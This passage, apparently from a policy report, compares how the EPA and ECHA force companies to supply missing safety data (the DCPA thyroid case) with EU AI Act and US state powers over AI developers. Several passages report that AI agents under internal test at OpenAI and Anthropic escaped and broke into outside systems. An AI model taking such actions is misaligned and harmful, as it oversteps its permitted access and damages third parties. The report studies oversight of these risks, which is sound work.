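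Like conditional approvals, these decisions came with a named gap in the evidence and interim limits, but they had no deadline for settling the question. Anthropic said it might relax the safeguards if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold, so it had some incentive to find out. In practice, both companies went on to apply the same level of protection to more capable models. A convincing study of whether a model helps novices in a laboratory can take months, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

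A developer that treats its model as dangerous no longer needs to prove that the model is harmless, but it does need to show that its safeguards work. A reviewer should therefore ask first for the results of safeguard tests. If the developer adds filters but withholds the results of attempts to defeat them, the safety case still lacks data, now on the safeguards rather than the model.

A condition that a developer sets for itself is very different from one that a regulator can enforce. Anthropic acted under its own policy, which it could rewrite without anyone else's agreement. About a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the security standard that the model would have to meet, so that the standard no longer covered insiders with access to the systems that process the model. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version that dropped an earlier promise not to train more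 capable models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic published both changes and may have had good reasons for them.

A pesticide company cannot change the conditions of its registration without the EPA's consent. It can ask for more time, but it may lose the registration if it ignores a condition. Regulation has an advantage over a developer's promise only if the agency uses these powers, as the EPA did in 2022 when it moved to suspend the weedkiller DCPA. A developer that keeps a strict promise may protect the public better than an agency that does not know which studies are overdue.

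California has tried an arrangement between the two. Since January 2026, large developers there have had to publish a safety framework and comply with it or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but the developer still writes the promise and can loosen it before breaking it, provided it publishes its reasons within 30 days. In the EU, the Commission has been able to restrict or recall general-purpose models since August 2026, but it does not approve them in advance, so it has no approval to attach a condition to.

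### Early access and late data

Delaying approval has drawbacks. Approving a pesticide substance takes seven to nine years in the EU and two to three in Canada, according to Belplant, the pesticide industry's trade association in Belgium and Luxembourg. Dorfmann argues in The Brussels Times' *Brussels faces test over farm red tape and food safety* (2026) that regulators are withdrawing old substances faster than they authorise new ones, and that farmers who cannot rotate between products find it harder to stop pests from becoming resistant. Delay can also harm health if a new product is safer than the one it replaces.

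Conditional approval can remove only part of this delay. It saves the time a company would have spent on the missing study, but it does not relieve a shortage of officials to assess the dossier, which the Commission gives as a main cause of late decisions. It also adds a second assessment later.

A simple calculation shows why the lateness of the data matters so much. Suppose that a product brings a benefit b each year and that the missing study is due in D years but arrives L years late. Suppose also that there is a chance p that the study will lead to a restriction, which would have prevented harm h each year. Early approval is then worthwhile if:

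b × D > p × h × (D + L)

Suppose p is 0.2, the rate in the Ombudsman's ten cases, and a study is due in two years. If the study arrives on time, early approval is worthwhile as long as the yearly harm is less than five times the yearly benefit. If it arrives eight years late, roughly as with foramsulfuron, the yearly harm must be less than the yearly benefit, because people are exposed to the harm for ten years instead of two while the benefit of early sales stays the same. This assumes that the harm is reversible and that a company barred from selling would have finished the study on time.

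Nobody has a reliable figure for how often data arrive late. If the EPA's 96% is roughly right, most American companies deliver, and the problem is a few studies that nobody follows up. The record is worse where companies could keep selling and the authorities let deadlines pass or moved them, as with the EU's footnoted flavourings and UK REACH. This suggests that early approval is reasonable when a product has clear benefits and the missing data are unlikely to reveal serious harm, provided the regulator can see what is overdue and is willing to act.

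The simplest improvement would be to end the approval on the due date unless the regulator has confirmed in writing that it has the data. The company would then have to chase the regulator, instead of the regulator chasing the company. The acetamiprid case shows the need for one exception. If the company has delivered the study but the regulator has not yet read it, the approval should continue, with a public record of who is responsible for the delay.

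## Orders to produce data, and suspension when they are not obeyed

American and European authorities can order a company to supply new safety data on a product it already sells, but their powers differ if the company ignores the order. The EPA can suspend a pesticide's registration solely because the company has not supplied the data. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) can order tests on an industrial chemical, but relies on national authorities to punish a company that does not run them.

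### How an American data call-in works

The EPA can issue an order called a data call-in whenever it decides it needs more data to keep a pesticide registered. The order can cover a pesticide that has been on sale for decades, whereas a conditional registration covers data that were missing when the agency granted it.

Every company that holds a registration for the pesticide has 90 days to show that it is taking "appropriate steps" to secure the data. Companies that sell the same pesticide can share the cost of a study. A company that thinks a test is unnecessary can ask the agency to waive it.

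If a company doesn't take appropriate steps in time, the EPA can issue a notice of intent to suspend its registration. According to a 2011 notice in the Federal Register, failure to meet a data call-in is itself a ground for suspension. The suspension takes effect after 30 days unless the company supplies the data or someone with a stake in the matter asks for a hearing. The hearing and decision should then take no more than 75 days, unless the parties agree to extend this.

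### The missing thyroid study

DCPA, sold as Dacthal, is a weedkiller that growers of broccoli, cabbages and onions apply before weeds emerge. The EU refused to approve it in 2009. Its only US registrant was AMVAC, the company whose EU renewal dossier for ethoprophos lacked a developmental neurotoxicity study.

The EPA reported in 1999 that DCPA probably affected the thyroid in rats, according to an order in the Federal Register (2024). Thyroid hormones help direct the growth of a fetus's brain, so the agency wanted to know whether a dose too small to affect a pregnant woman could still affect her baby. In 2013 it ordered AMVAC to supply more than 20 studies, including a comparative thyroid assay, in which a laboratory doses pregnant rats and measures thyroid hormones in both the mothers and their young.

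The data were due in January 2016, according to the EPA (2024). By 2021 AMVAC had submitted several studies that the agency judged insufficient, but it had not submitted the thyroid study. AMVAC had also sent more than 20 requests to waive requirements. The EPA (2022) complained that reviewing the studies and requests took staff time it could have spent on other companies' applications.

In May 2021 AMVAC submitted a preliminary report used to choose the doses for the thyroid study. The data suggested that DCPA affected the thyroid at lower doses than previously known, and that it might affect a fetus at doses too low to harm an adult. The report did not satisfy the order, but its findings made the full study more urgent.

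On 28 April 2022 the EPA issued a notice of intent to suspend AMVAC's registration for technical-grade DCPA, the concentrated form used to make the products farmers buy. The agency accused AMVAC of failing to submit required data, not of hiding a finished study. The missing thyroid study was therefore a data gap, and nobody could fairly have inferred its result from the company's failure to submit it.

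### AMVAC's defence

AMVAC replied that it was taking appropriate steps and that only about 20 of some 89 data requirements were in dispute. The EPA referred to "more than 20 studies" in its announcements, so the two sides were apparently counting different things.

That is a reasonable answer to a charge of ignoring the order altogether. It is a weaker answer to the agency's main concern, because the EPA could not complete its assessment of the risk to human health without the thyroid study, however many other studies it had received.

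The waiver requests are harder to judge. Regulators sometimes ask for tests that turn out to be unnecessary, so a company has good reason to wait for an answer before paying for a test and using more animals. But if a pending request excuses a company from starting the test, the company can postpone the test for years by sending one request after another.

### Can the EPA suspend a product without proving harm?

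The EPA did not have to show that DCPA was dangerous. By law, a hearing on missing data can consider only whether the company committed the failure alleged in the notice and whether the agency's plan for existing stocks is lawful. The company cannot win by arguing that its pesticide is safe, since it has not supplied the evidence that would settle that question.

The agency can suspend a product when the company fails to supply data it was ordered to produce, because the burden of proof stays with the company after approval. But the agency could suspend a safe and useful product over a study that would have changed nothing. A company can reduce that risk by asking for a waiver early, and the suspension ends once the company supplies the data.

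The law's wording leaves more room for argument about what counts as a failure. A company breaks the rule if it "failed to take appropriate steps to secure the data", which could mean that it missed the deadline or that it did not try hard enough. The first reading makes the deadline binding. The second is fairer to a company whose laboratory has to repeat a study through no fault of its own, but a judge would have to examine years of letters about test methods, waivers and partial results.

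The suspension took effect on 22 August 2023, after a hearing and an appeal. That was almost 16 months after the notice, although the law provides for a decision within 75 days of a request for a hearing.

### What the study found

AMVAC delivered the full thyroid study in August 2022, more than six and a half years late, while the dispute was ongoing. The notice may have hurried the company but probably did not prompt the study, since the preliminary work was finished a year before the notice.

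According to the Federal Register, DCPA disturbed thyroid hormones in fetal rats at 1 mg per kilogram of body weight a day. Their mothers showed no harmful thyroid effects at 10 mg/kg. The EPA estimated that people who mix, load or apply DCPA could absorb up to 2.42 mg/kg a day, which is already above the dose that affected the fetuses:

2.42 mg/kg ÷ 1 mg/kg ≈ 2.4

The highest estimated exposure therefore exceeded a harmful dose even before the agency applied any uncertainty factor. The 2.42 figure is a maximum, so many workers would have absorbed less, and a rat fetus is an imperfect guide to a human one, but neither point is very reassuring when the margin is so poor.

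The EPA published its assessment of these risks in May 2023. Protective equipment did not reduce them enough for people applying the weedkiller. Product labels set a 12-hour wait before workers could enter treated fields, but for many crops and tasks the EPA found unsafe levels after 25 days or more. Drifting spray was a concern more than 300 feet from the edge of a field, so a pregnant woman living nearby could be at risk without knowing it.

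The agency linked such hormone changes to low birth weight, impaired brain development, lower IQ and poorer motor skills in children. These effects may not be obvious at birth, and a doctor who noticed them later would be unlikely to connect them with a pesticide. Reports of illness among farm families therefore could not have replaced the missing study.

### From missing data to an emergency

The suspension of August 2023 covered only technical-grade DCPA. AMVAC could no longer make weedkiller from it, but shops could still sell and farmers could still use what AMVAC had already made. AMVAC had also been free to keep making products during the 16 months between the notice and the suspension.

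When the suspension began, the EPA had held the thyroid study for a year and had published its findings. It still lifted the suspension in November 2023, because AMVAC had submitted enough data. A suspension for missing data ends when the company submits the data, even if they show that the product is dangerous. To keep DCPA off the market, the agency had to start a new case, based on harm, under a different part of the law.

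It had three ways to do this:

- **Cancellation** ends a registration permanently. It takes at least several months if the company accepts it, and may take years if the company contests it.
- **Ordinary suspension** stops sales while cancellation proceeds, but a contested case would probably take several months.
- **Emergency suspension** takes effect at once, before any hearing.

AMVAC meanwhile proposed changes to how people could use DCPA. In December 2023 it gave up the product's use on turf, which ended the exposure of people on golf courses and sports fields. The EPA concluded that the company's other proposals did not adequately protect people who worked with or near DCPA. In April 2024 the agency took the rare step of warning farmworkers directly while it prepared to act.

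On 6 August 2024 the EPA issued an emergency order suspending every DCPA product. To do so, it had to find that DCPA posed an "imminent hazard", meaning that its use during the time needed for cancellation would probably cause unreasonable harm. It also had to find that serious harm was likely even in the shorter time needed for a suspension hearing.

The EPA also had to weigh the weedkiller's benefits to growers, though only roughly, given the urgency. It rated them high for bok choy, collards and kale, which have few alternative weedkillers, and for green onions and leeks in California. Growers who transplant broccoli or cabbage seedlings had adequate alternatives. The agency decided that the risk to unborn children outweighed the benefits.

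AMVAC had promised to stop selling DCPA until the EPA approved new labels. The EPA said it did not rely on this promise because it could not enforce it and because growers still had stocks from earlier sales. The emergency order banned all use of those stocks and allowed people to move them only to return them to AMVAC.

On 19 August, 13 days after the order, AMVAC wrote to the EPA that it would voluntarily cancel its remaining American registrations. It later announced that it would do the same in other countries. The EPA's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Current Status of Dimethyl Tetrachloroterephthalate* dates the announcement of the final cancellation to 22 October 2024, and the cancellation order (EPA, 2024) appeared in the Federal Register the next day. AMVAC set up a programme to take back unused stock.

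Emergency suspension is the EPA's strongest power, and this was its first use in almost 40 years. AMVAC gave up the product within two weeks. But the EPA acted 15 months after its May 2023 assessment, which was a long delay for a hazard it called imminent. The delay was partly excusable, because the agency had to examine AMVAC's proposals and prepare an order that could survive a challenge.

### How REACH orders missing data

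Under REACH, ECHA looks for missing data through compliance checks. The law originally required it to check at least 5% of the dossiers in each tonnage band. In 2020 the European Commission raised this to 20%, with later deadlines for chemicals that companies make or import in smaller amounts. The procedure has five steps:

1. **Check.** ECHA compares a dossier with the tests that the law requires for that tonnage. It also examines any argument for leaving a test out, such as read-across from a similar substance.
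2. **Draft decision.** If data are missing, ECHA has up to 12 months from the start of the check to write a draft decision that lists them and sets a deadline. The company has 30 days to comment.
3. **Final decision.** National authorities have 30 days to propose changes. If none does, ECHA adopts the decision. Otherwise a committee of member states must agree on it unanimously, and the Commission decides if the committee cannot.
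4. **Testing.** The company runs the tests by the deadline, which is often years away for long animal studies. It can instead appeal to ECHA's Board of Appeal within three months, and the decision has no effect until the board rules.
5. **Follow-up.** After the deadline, ECHA examines what the company has sent. It tells the Commission and the member states what it concludes, and national authorities can take enforcement action if the data are still missing.

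A company can also avoid the order by no longer making or importing the chemical. If it stops after receiving the draft decision, it loses its registration and ECHA normally cannot ask it for more data. Other companies may still sell the same chemical.

In 2025 ECHA carried out 214 compliance checks and adopted 208 decisions. It also assessed 241 replies to decisions and judged 70% of them sufficient, leaving about 72 insufficient. Most of the replies answered decisions from earlier years because the required tests take so long, so the replies and the 2025 decisions do not cover the same group of companies.

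The 70% figure suggests that most companies that reply do what ECHA asked. It does not measure how many obey on time, and it leaves out companies that sent nothing, because it is a percentage of replies. A sufficient reply also does not mean that the chemical is safe. AMVAC's thyroid study would have counted as a success by this measure, because it supplied what the agency had asked for.

### Who must act when the data do not come

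The REACH regulation does not specify what should happen when a company is ordered to run a test and submits an argument instead. The EU courts settled much of this question in a case brought by Esso Raffinage, a French oil refiner.

In 2012 ECHA ordered Esso Raffinage to supply a study, in a second animal species, of how one of its substances affected development before birth. The company sent other information instead and argued that this made the study unnecessary. In 2015 ECHA wrote to the French authorities that the company had not complied. ECHA regarded this "statement of non-compliance" as a notice to the authority that would enforce the order, not as a decision the company could challenge.

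The General Court annulled the letter in 2018. It held that ECHA had to examine the new information and reach a formal decision on it, through the same procedure as for the original order. Germany appealed, arguing that national authorities were responsible for judging whether the company had complied. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rejected the appeal in January 2021.

ECHA therefore decides whether a company's answer meets the legal requirements, and national authorities decide what to do about a company that has failed to meet them. This makes sense for judging the science, because 27 countries might otherwise each reach a different view of the same study. The arrangement also gives the company a chance to comment and to appeal before anyone punishes it.

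It does have a drawback, because a company that sends a weak argument can obtain a second round of procedure. Suppose ECHA needs 12 months to draft a decision and another two for comments, and the company then has 24 months to run a test:

12 + 2 + 24 = 38 months

If the company sends an argument at the deadline and ECHA needs another 14 months to reject it, 52 months will have passed without a test. The test would bring the total to 76 months, more than six years. ECHA could shorten this by rejecting weak arguments faster, since the 12 months are a maximum.

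Appeals add further delay. In 2014 ECHA ordered tests on triclosan, an antibacterial chemical, including a developmental neurotoxicity study in rats. The order came from a related procedure, in which a member state evaluates a substance that may pose a risk. The producer, BASF Grenzach, appealed, and the Board of Appeal upheld most of the order in December 2016. The company then took the case to the General Court and lost in September 2019. Only the first appeal automatically gave the company more time, because going to court does not by itself suspend an order.

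### Whether a registration can be revoked

ECHA can refuse to register a chemical if the company's dossier is incomplete, but REACH gives it no express power to cancel an existing registration when the company ignores a later order for data. Esso Raffinage won a ruling on who judges compliance, but the ruling did not create this power.

National authorities can fine the company or use other powers under their own laws to stop it from selling. REACH requires penalties to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" but leaves the amounts to each country, so the same failure can cost a company more in one member state than in another. A national authority may also hesitate to stop a local factory over a study that an agency in Helsinki requested.

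In 2020 the Commission promised to strengthen the "no data, no market" rule by revoking the registration numbers of companies that did not comply. Revocation would give ECHA's orders a consequence similar to an American suspension. The promise was part of a wider revision of REACH, which the Commission first planned to propose in 2022 and later put off until the end of 2025. In September 2025 the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of its proposals, rejected the assessment of the revision's costs and benefits, and the Commission missed the end-of-2025 deadline too.

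Revocation could harm companies that have done nothing wrong. In a joint registration, the other companies could lose their right to sell if the lead company, which submits the shared studies, misses a deadline. A fair rule would warn every member of the group and give the others time to supply the study themselves. It would also need to allow appeals without letting a company use them to keep its product on the market for years.

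### Delay, its costs and stock already sold

American law provides a faster route to suspension than REACH does, but the EPA was slow to use it. The DCPA data were due in January 2016, and the EPA issued its notice of intent to suspend more than six years later, though the procedure did not require it to wait. Under REACH, much of the delay comes from the procedure, so even a diligent agency can do less to avoid it.

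In both systems the company usually keeps selling while the data are missing, so most of the burden of delay falls on others. AMVAC sold DCPA for more than eight years after the data were due. During that time, pregnant workers and their children faced the health risk, and EPA staff did much of the administrative work. Growers of kale and leeks then lost the product abruptly. If the study had arrived on time, the agency could have limited use while giving growers a season or two to find alternatives.

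As the only registrant, AMVAC would have had to pay for the studies alone, but it also kept all the sales. Under REACH, many companies often share the cost of a test, which makes it more affordable but gives each company a reason to wait for another to organise it.

The two systems also differ in what happens to the product while the data are missing and after the authority acts:

| Measure | New production | Stock already made or sold |
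|---|---|---|
| US suspension for missing data, as applied to DCPA | AMVAC could not make new products from the technical-grade material | Farmers and shops could go on selling and using it |
| US emergency suspension of DCPA | AMVAC could not sell or distribute it | Nobody could sell or use it; people could only return it |
| ECHA finding that data are still missing | Continues unless a national authority stops it | Sale and use continue unless a national authority intervenes |

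Letting people use existing stock is reasonable when nobody knows whether a product is harmful, because farmers have already paid for it and disposal carries its own risks. The case is weaker when preliminary data already point to serious harm, as they did for DCPA from 2021. The EPA could then limit the stock a company builds up after a notice, for example by capping production at the company's average monthly output. It could also require stronger warnings on those products until the study arrives, so that a pregnant worker would know the product's safety was in doubt.

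## Legal powers to obtain documents from AI developers and test their models

The European Commission has more power over AI developers than the European Chemicals Agency has over chemical companies. The Commission can demand documents about a general-purpose model, test the model, order the developer to withdraw it and impose a fine, without relying on a national authority. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, carries out most of this work.

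These powers became enforceable on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce began to apply. But developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor.

### The EU procedure in order

The AI Office prefers to start informally. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its first choice, and keeps its formal powers for cases that these talks do not settle. The procedure in the Act has five steps, the first of which is optional:

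1. **Structured dialogue.** The AI Office may ask the developer about its internal tests, safeguards and procedures before it requests documents, access to a model or corrective measures.
2. **Request for documents.** Under *Article 91*, in the European Commission's published text, the Commission can ask for the documentation that the Act requires a developer to keep, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. It must specify the information, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The company stays responsible even if its lawyers reply for it.
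3. **Evaluation.** The European Commission's text of *Article 92* lets the AI Office test a model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can do this to assess compliance when the documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. To investigate a systemic risk, it does not have to request documents first.
4. **Corrective measures.** Under *Article 93*, as the European Commission publishes it, the Commission can require a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action.
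5. **Fines.** The maximum is €15 million or 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists the grounds, which include ignoring a request for information, answering it misleadingly and refusing access to a model. The developer must have acted intentionally or negligently.

A panel of independent scientists can send the Commission an alert about a model by simple majority, and a third of its members can authorise a request for information, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission then decides whether to put the request to the developer.

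The maximum fine is €15 million or, for companies with a turnover above €500 million, 3% of turnover. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. If the chance of detection were one in four, the expected fine would be at most €150 million, or less than three days' sales. A developer that gained a week's sales by hiding a bad result would therefore gain more than the expected fine.

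An order to withdraw the model could cost a developer more than a fine. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) quotes Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, who thinks that having to stop using a system could hurt more than a one-time penalty. He expects corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year.

### What the Commission has used so far

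By early December 2026 the Commission had publicly used only its power to request information. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission sent the first formal requests on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August.

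One set of questions covered security, testing by external evaluators and monitoring of models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said it went to about ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese developers (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko"*). The other set covered copyright and went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data or joined the informal talks. Virkkunen said about 20 companies received it, while Mondaq reports more than 30.

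The missing summaries were easy to spot because the Act requires developers to publish them, but a missing safety test is harder to spot without a register.

Article 91 obliges developers of general-purpose models to supply the information the AI Office requested in its August letters, and a developer that ignores the request risks a fine. The office called the letters a "Simple request for information", which may have led some recipients to think a reply was optional. Under separate rules for certain AI systems, according to Mondaq, a company does not have to answer a "simple" request.

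The Commission then turned to the summer's break-ins by AI models under test. OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On 6 November it sent both companies further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe and which models were responsible.

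KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Commission received the replies on 24 November. Unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* say the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

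The Commission also threatened stronger action on 11 September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December it had not issued any such order or imposed a fine. Even so, it has moved much faster than the EPA did with DCPA.

### Does the Act cover tests inside a developer's laboratory?

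The incidents may be a poor test of the new powers because they happened during internal testing. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption puts the internal tests outside the Commission's authority.

The opposing argument is that developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks of developing them, as well as the risks of selling them. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This argument is stronger if the developer already sells the model, or a close version of it, in the EU, and much weaker if the developer has only used the model in-house.

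If the developers' reading prevails, the Commission could still ask for internal results that are relevant to a model on sale. But it would have little basis for demanding records about a model that was never released, even if that model had broken into a European company's computer systems.

### What access to a model can include

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out how an evaluation under *Article 92* works. The European Commission adopted it on 20 July 2026, and it entered into force on 10 August, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

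To test a model, the Commission adopts a decision that specifies the access it wants, the technical means and the deadline. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. It can include:

- the ordinary programming interface that customers use;
- the source code and the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned;
- the computers that run the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it is working;
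- every level of access that the developer gives its own staff.

Staff-level access matters because customers can use a model only with its safeguards on. If the model refuses to help with a weapon, a tester with only customer access can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or a filter blocked the answer. A tester who can remove the filter, or train the model further to draw out hidden abilities, can find out which.

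The developer must also ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. Otherwise, it could grant access that is useless in practice. Suppose a test consists of 400 attempts to defeat a safeguard, each needing 200 exchanges with the model, for a total of 80,000 exchanges. The test would take almost eight weeks at one exchange a minute, but about 13 hours at 100 a minute. The Commission can therefore specify a minimum speed and capacity in its decision.

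The Commission can require the developer to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation. A developer that could read the test questions might train its next model to answer them well, which would spoil the test for later use. But without these logs, the developer will have no record of its own to help settle a disputed result or investigate misuse of the access, so the Commission should keep a full log itself.

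### Who can test on the Commission's behalf

The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. It normally chooses them through an open call, from which it can build a standing list, but it can appoint members of its scientific panel directly. It can also use ordinary public procurement.

Experts must be independent of every AI developer, including those whose models they are not testing. The Commission judges this by considering shared ownership, management, staff and resources; contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months; and the expert's previous appointments by the Commission. Each expert signs a declaration of interests and must remain independent throughout the appointment.

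The regulation requires the Commission to consider these ties but does not make every tie disqualifying. This flexibility is useful because the people with the most experience testing advanced models have often gained it by working for developers. If the Commission excluded all of them, it might be left with independent experts who had never tested such a model. Being too lenient could lead a developer to object that a rival's contractor was examining its weights, or the public to worry that an expert was hoping for the developer's next contract.

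The developer can send the Commission reasoned objections to an expert. For those objections to end the appointment, the developer must "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert does not meet the criteria. This standard makes it harder for a developer to delay a test by challenging one expert after another. The Commission can also dismiss an expert if the expert fails to keep confidential information secure or if a change in circumstances casts serious doubt on their independence.

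### Urgent orders and reopened cases

Before it opens formal proceedings, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to one.

This resembles the EPA's emergency suspension of DCPA more than its earlier suspension for missing data. A missing test report alone would probably not justify an interim measure against an AI model, because the Commission must also point to a risk of serious damage. But a developer's refusal to explain a known incident could strengthen the case for acting quickly.

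The Commission also has to know that a release is coming in order to stop it. Developers must notify the Commission when a model's training passes the 10²⁵ threshold, which gives it some warning, but the notification does not have to include test results.

A developer that faces a fine has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It can ask for more time, and the Commission has to consider whether the extension would harm the investigation. A file that the Commission can't open counts as not received, so a developer can't meet a deadline by sending a corrupted report. The sender does get a chance to replace the file.

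The Commission can reopen a closed case if it discovers that the developer's information was incomplete, incorrect or misleading, if the developer breaks a binding commitment, or if the model's risks change significantly. A developer that withholds a bad result therefore cannot rely on a favourable decision to protect it.

The time limit for fines could weaken these powers. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct is continuing, from the day it ends. Each formal step in the investigation restarts the five-year period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. A result can stay hidden for longer than that, as the fluazinam report did. A developer that answered a request incompletely in 2026 might argue that its offence ended the day it replied. The Commission would want to treat the omission as continuing until the developer supplied the missing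 report.

### Trade secrets and the Commission's file

A developer must give the Commission any confidential material it properly requests, because neither Article 91 nor Article 92 contains an exception for trade secrets. Disputes are usually about who else can see the material. A company facing a fine has the right to examine the evidence against it, which may include documents from a rival, a customer or a whistleblower.

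The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file under strict terms, but cannot pass the contents to the company. The company gets versions of the cited documents with the secrets removed.

The supplier of a document may have to identify each secret in it, justify the claim and provide a redacted version with a short description of every passage removed. Otherwise, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. This works like a penalty default, because a supplier that says nothing can lose its protection, and it discourages companies from marking every page "confidential". Even a justified claim can fail if there is an overriding interest in disclosure. The supplier then has a week to object, and the Commission must give reasons and at least another week's notice before it releases the information.

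Security is a harder problem than commercial secrecy because a thief who copied a model's weights could use the model without safeguards. The Commission must assess an expert's security arrangements before appointing them. For the most capable models, giving experts staff-level access on the developer's computers, with the developer's logging switched off, would often be safer than moving the weights elsewhere.

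### Three American state laws

American states have weaker powers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to disclose information but do not let regulators stop a release or mandate particular safeguards, as Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out.

**California**'s SB 53 is already in force. Large developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new advanced model when they release it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use in-house, and report critical safety incidents to it within 15 days. If an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

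SB 53 lets developers make redactions in the documents they publish to protect trade secrets and security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator who later obtained that version could check whether a redaction protected sensitive information or only concealed an unfavorable result.

**New York's** RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027 to advanced-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The state has already opened registration for these developers, so officials will have a list of the companies required to report.

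Illinois goes further with SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, large developers must undergo an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor could compare a developer's publications with its internal records, which readers of a published framework cannot do. How much this reveals will depend on whether auditors see a complete list of tests or only the reports the developer selects. Nimrod's independent adviser signed off the safety case without reading the reports, so the auditor's work also needs some check.

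A $1 million fine is less than half an hour's sales for a company with annual sales of €20 billion. The laws in California and New York therefore rely heavily on publicity and on developers' fear that investors, customers or employees will notice a false statement. State authorities may also be able to use their general investigative powers. Virkkunen said in November that several American states were investigating the summer's incidents, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

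### Proposals for mandatory outside testing

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined a stronger American law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI labs and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

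David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture means companies bend regulation to serve their own interests. Anthropic can pay for outside tests and withstand a 90-day wait more easily than a small rival can, and its staff know enough about testing to strongly influence the rules.

The objection is a good reason to examine who would write the tests and which companies would have to take them. It is a weaker reason to reject testing altogether, because compulsory tests would also take away Anthropic's freedom to decide what outsiders see. To limit the burden on small companies, Congress could exempt those below a revenue threshold, as New York does. It could also bar evaluators from working for the companies they test. A small company with a very dangerous model would still need some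 scrutiny, so the exemption should not depend on revenue alone.

The *Just Security* article proposes a narrower power. Regulators would test a model when its developer wanted to make it broadly available, and could stop the release if the risk of harm exceeded a threshold set in advance. The article argues that this would protect innovation because regulators would stay out of training and internal testing. But a check at release would have come too late to prevent the summer's incidents, because the models did their damage during tests.

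### Knowing what to ask for

The Commission can demand any document it needs, but it has to know enough to ask for it. Virkkunen told journalists that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO, she added that companies did not always know what their own AI agents were doing. Anthropic did not know about its first three incidents until it searched its records, so a request in June for every known incident would have missed them.

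Without a register of evaluations, the Commission could first ask a developer for an index of its substantial safety evaluations of a model, including any it stopped early, and then choose which reports to read in full. A developer that left out a bad result could be fined for supplying incomplete information. For incidents, the Commission could also ask how the developer searched its records, because a report of no incidents means little if the developer has not looked for them.

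The AI Office can also get information from a developer's staff and contractors, through an anonymous reporting tool, and from companies that build products on the developer's model, which can file complaints. An engineer might know the name of an evaluation that the developer left off its index. A company building on the model is more likely to notice that the model's behaviour differs from its documentation.

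### Judging the answers

Once the documents arrive, the Commission has to decide whether the model is safe enough. The AI Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks but does not specify how far, which the *Just Security* article criticizes. Two people could read the same report of 30 successful attacks in 400 attempts and disagree about whether the developer had broken the law. According to TVN24, the Commission sent guidance on external evaluation with its requests, which should make the answers easier to compare. Setting a pass mark before each evaluation would also help.

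Because no one has to approve a model before release, the public may already be using it while this argument goes on. Developers can also change or replace a model within months. A legal procedure that involves a consultation, a decision, a deadline and weeks of testing may end with a verdict on a model that few people still use.

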